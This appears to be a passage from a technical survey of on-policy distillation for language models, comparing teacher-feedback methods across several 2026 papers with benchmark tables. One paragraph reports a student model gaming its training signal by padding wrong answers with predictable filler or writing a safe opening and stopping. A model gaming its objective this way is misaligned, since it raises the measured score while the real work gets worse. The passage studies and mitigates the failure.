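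Repetition loops cause a different problem. If the student has written the same sentence five times, the teacher also assigns high probability to writing it a sixth time. The two models' predictions are then similar, so the training signal is close to zero even though the text is useless.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a third possibility, that the teacher's probabilities flatten out after an error. Every continuation then looks unlikely, and the teacher can only discourage whatever the student wrote. The paper's main evidence is that the student gives its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher does. But this is true on average for any teacher, even a perfect one, because the average gap in log probability is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative.

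*Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a contrasting example, in which the teacher's advice was both confident and useful. After a wrong turn in the student's reasoning, the teacher gave "But" a probability of 74%, while the student gave "So" 51%.

### Whether the teacher can still finish the problem

A direct test is to give the teacher part of a student's answer and let it write the rest. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this with Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematics problems. They used self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model as the student with the reference solution added to its prompt. They sorted the student's answers into right and wrong, cut them off at different points, and measured how often the teacher reached the right answer from each point.

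The teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose when it continued from longer prefixes of right answers, but fell markedly with longer prefixes of wrong answers, even though its prompt contained the solution. The wrong answers probably came from harder problems, which could explain lower accuracy overall but not the decline as prefixes got longer.

Xu and colleagues tested a separate teacher, Qwen3-4B, with a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 128 problems. The teacher took over whenever its most probable next token was a word like "Wait" or "But" and no such word was among the student's five most probable tokens. It wrote a short passage, and then the student continued.

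| Who wrote the solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student alone | 27.7% |
| Student, with the teacher adding one word at each takeover | 35.0% |
| Student, with the teacher adding six more paragraphs at each takeover | 43.6% |
| Teacher alone | 60.6% |

The single words made up 0.35% of the text but raised accuracy by 7 points. When the teacher wrote six paragraphs per takeover, it produced 29% of the text, but accuracy was still 17 points below the teacher's own.

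Early help seemed to matter most. With takeover length fixed, accuracy was 42.0% when the teacher took over at the first opportunities, and fell to 34.0% and then 29.5% as it skipped more of them. But skipping opportunities probably also meant fewer takeovers, so timing may not explain the whole drop.

### When the loss and accuracy fall together

If a teacher's predictions are poor after errors, a student trained mostly on its own errors could match the teacher more closely and still get worse. To test this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, selected 1,034 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved at most 75% of the time. They trained the student on 904 of them with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student's KL divergence from the teacher fell throughout training, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME did not improve.

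Accuracy fell in all eight configurations counted, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the results were independent. They weren't fully independent, because many of the tests used the same 30 problems and the same untrained student for comparison. That student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three runs, so the baseline was uncertain. The eight also included one configuration with no teacher and one that imitated reference solutions. Counting only the five main configurations raises the probability of a chance result from less than 1% to 6%.

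In an easier setting, the same program raised a half-billion-parameter student model's score on 1,319 school mathematics problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. This rules out a general fault in the program, but the two settings used different models and problems of different difficulty. The study therefore suggests that training on failures is risky, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that a student can also improve its score from the teacher by changing the length of its answers. Suppose a wrong answer has 200 tokens with an average signal of −0.5 per token. If the student adds 800 tokens of filler that the teacher finds perfectly predictable, the average rises to −0.1, although the answer is still wrong. In one training run, answers grew to the length limit and accuracy collapsed. In another, the student learned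 to write a safe opening and stop. The average signal rose in both runs. Limiting or compressing the signal for each token prevented these failures.

Of four teachers for the same small student, the most capable was the least effective, and its student stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME. This teacher's average signal was lower on the student's right answers than on its wrong ones, so training favored the wrong answers. A smaller teacher trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning produced the best final student.

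### Bad advice in good states

A teacher can also be wrong when the student is right. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, distilled large models into small ones for multi-turn tasks. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, one student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above its teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% with further training. Nine of the 11 runs they examined showed a similar rise and fall.

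Their explanation is that distillation fixes the student's weaknesses faster than it removes its strengths. In a simplified example, a task needs two correct decisions, and the teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second. If it reaches 83% on the second while still at 99% on the first, its success rate can reach 82%. Continued imitation then lowers its accuracy on the first decision towards 83%, and its success rate falls towards the teacher's 69%.

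The measured probabilities fit this account. In another student, the probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates near the peak. Zhong and colleagues therefore ignore the teacher when it gives an action from a successful rollout a lower probability than the student does. They also add a penalty if the probability of such an action falls below 50%. Final success rates were up to 15.2 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The method needs a reliable check of whether each rollout succeeded, and a successful rollout can still include poor actions.

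### Whether mixing only trades one bias for another

If students and teachers both make mistakes in states the student reaches, a mixture of student and teacher states looks like a natural compromise. Speculative distillation mixes them within each answer. The student proposes the next token or step, and the program keeps it if the teacher gives it a high enough probability. Otherwise the teacher writes a replacement, and the student continues from there.

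Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that no mixture can solve the problem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training states that come from the student. They define a total risk and give it the lower bound

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim q}\big[H(p(\cdot\mid s))\big]+(1-\alpha)\,D(p,q).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which is high when the teacher spreads its probability over many continuations. $D$ is the distance between the teacher's text and the student's. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the teacher's unreliable predictions, and a smaller one puts more weight on drift, so the paper concludes that mixing is a zero-sum trade.

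The argument depends on three premises, all of them doubtful:

- **The teacher's advice is useless on the student's states.** Their proof assumes that the student's text is so unusual that the teacher falls back on nearly uniform guesses. But many student states contain no error, and the completion tests show that a teacher can do well from them.
- **Training on the teacher's states must lead to drift that grows with the square of the length.** Like the quadratic bound for imitation, their theorem gives only an upper limit, but the trade-off argument uses it as a minimum.
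- **The two penalties do not depend on the mixture.** $D$ depends on how the student was trained, and even a modest share of its own states could reduce it a lot.

The third premise matters most. Suppose the penalty for bad advice is 6, and the penalty for drift is 10 when the training data contains no student states and 2 when half of it is student states. The weighted total is 10 with no student states, 6 with only student states, and 4 with an even mixture, so mixing could be better than either extreme.

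Their own results are also mixed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with two different teachers and averaged 11 scores from three mathematics tests. The threshold in the table sets how readily speculative distillation accepts the student's steps:

| Training method | Qwen3-32B as teacher | gpt-oss-120b as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Random choice of student or teacher at each step | 55.0 | 63.9 |
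| Speculative distillation, threshold 0.6 | 58.1 | 66.7 |
| Speculative distillation, threshold 0.8 | 59.4 | 75.1 |
| Speculative distillation, threshold 1.0 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| Backtracking | 66.6 | 77.6 |

With the first teacher, all four mixtures beat fine-tuning, which suggests that mixing helps. With the second teacher, only one did, so the gain from 68.3 to 75.1 depends on choosing the right threshold. The table has no row for training on the student's states alone, so it doesn't show whether a mixture beats both that and fine-tuning.

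A smaller experiment included that comparison, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On the 2024 AIME, fine-tuning scored 18.8%, speculative distillation 20.4%, on-policy distillation 32.9% and backtracking 33.8%. In this experiment, mixing did much worse than using only the student's states. But on-policy distillation did about as well as backtracking, which would be surprising if the teacher's feedback on student states were mostly noise.

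### Backtracking, handing over and rewriting

The backtracking method of Wang, Yan and colleagues keeps the student's mistakes in the training text but has the teacher write its correction without seeing them. As the student writes each reasoning step, the program computes the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher assigns to the step's tokens. If this mean falls below a threshold, the program finds the step where it dropped most sharply and returns to the point just before that step. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may be reasonable there.

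The teacher then finishes the solution from that earlier point. The training text is the student's work, including the bad steps, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's continuation. Suppose the student's error is in step 4 but the teacher's probability only crosses the threshold at step 6. The teacher writes a new solution from the end of step 3, and the student learns to produce it after step 6. Without the return to an earlier step, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 34.2% to 30.8%. That test has only 30 problems, but the 2025 score also fell, from 31.7% to 27.9%.

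Backtracking takes more work to prepare than a fixed set of solutions, but it needs less memory than on-policy distillation and doesn't require the two models to use the same tokens. Its weak point is the test for errors, because the teacher can assign a low probability to a student's step that is correct but phrased differently from how the teacher would have put it, as well as to one that is wrong.

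Xu and colleagues instead let the teacher take over during the solution and then hand back control. The "Wait" or "But" test described above triggers each takeover, which lasts about three paragraphs, and the rollout ends after the second. This keeps the training text to an average of 2,296 tokens, compared with 4,658 for ordinary on-policy distillation. In a version with one takeover, stopping at the first trigger raised average accuracy from 41.2% to 43.5%, and adding the teacher's passage before stopping raised it to 46.3%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from leaving out what the student would have written after the trigger.

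Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's answer once it is complete, and they use the improved version as the training text. The rewritten answer stays close to the student's approach but can fix an early mistake. The teacher has to generate extra text, but the new answers are often shorter, so total training time was nearly the same for one of their models. Jiang and colleagues report average gains over ordinary on-policy distillation of 1.6 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

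Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on eight mathematics benchmarks and got a very different result for rewriting:

| Training method | 0.6-billion-parameter student | 1.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| Rewriting | 18.1% | 30.7% |
| Speculative distillation | 24.4% | 42.4% |
| Cutting rollouts at 4,096 tokens | 30.4% | 45.5% |
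| Handing over | 31.0% | 47.0% |

They say the rewritten solutions often showed signs of editing and did not read like a natural attempt at the problem. A student can't produce such text in one go, because it has no draft to edit. The two studies also used different teachers. Jiang and colleagues had their smallest student write out long reasoning first, while Xu and colleagues switched that mode off. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study tests them separately.

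In both studies, speculative distillation worked slightly better than on-policy distillation for the larger student but worse for the smaller one. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the smaller student's mathematics average fell below its untrained level (21.6% against 24.4%). A weak student needs more replacements, so its training text may contain fewer of the long drifts that it will produce in use.

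### Cutting rollouts short and weighting by reliability

Cutting every rollout at a fixed length takes the least compute of these remedies. It assumes that the teacher's feedback gets worse as the text gets longer. In the table above, it gave most of the benefit of handing over, but Xu and colleagues tried four lengths and reported the best one.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found no such benefit in self-distillation. These are average scores on three mathematics competitions:

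| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation on full rollouts | 42.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Cutting every rollout | 38.2 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| More weight on later tokens | 43.3 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Cutting only wrong rollouts | 44.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

Cutting every rollout short discards useful guidance on correct answers, where the teacher stays reliable to the end. The paper's method, in the last row, cuts only wrong answers, at the point after which the teacher's average uncertainty is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this point came after only 100 tokens, so the method leaves out nearly all of a long wrong answer. The method also uses forward KL for right answers and reverse KL for wrong ones, but removing the cut while keeping that rule lowered the scores.

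The method in the third row of the table does the opposite of truncation. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at points in correct solutions where the teacher was uncertain among several next tokens. They forced the student to use the teacher's alternatives and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The alternatives usually led to wrong answers at only 8 of 279 points, and those 8 tended to come early. The method therefore gives later tokens more weight, which raised scores by about one point on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and made no difference on an easier test.

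Eight points are little evidence for a general rule, and the result doesn't contradict the case for cutting wrong rollouts. Liu and colleagues studied correct solutions, where fewer decisions remain near the end, whereas later text in a wrong solution builds on the error. Position alone is therefore a poor guide to the teacher's reliability, but it is much more useful when combined with a check of the final answer.

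Ai and colleagues estimate the teacher's reliability without having it finish any partial answers. They first check which training problems the teacher can solve, and train a copy of the student on those alone. For the remaining problems, they measure how much this training raised the probability of each of the student's stored answers. Answers that became consistently more likely get more weight in the final training, but none gets a weight of zero, because a teacher that fails a problem can still provide good guidance on parts of it.

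This raised the offline method's score on the 2024 AIME from 66.4% to 69.1% and took about 22 GPU hours, roughly half the compute of typical online methods. But the student's answers are fixed before training starts. As the student improves, it will reach states that these answers don't include and for which there is no stored advice.
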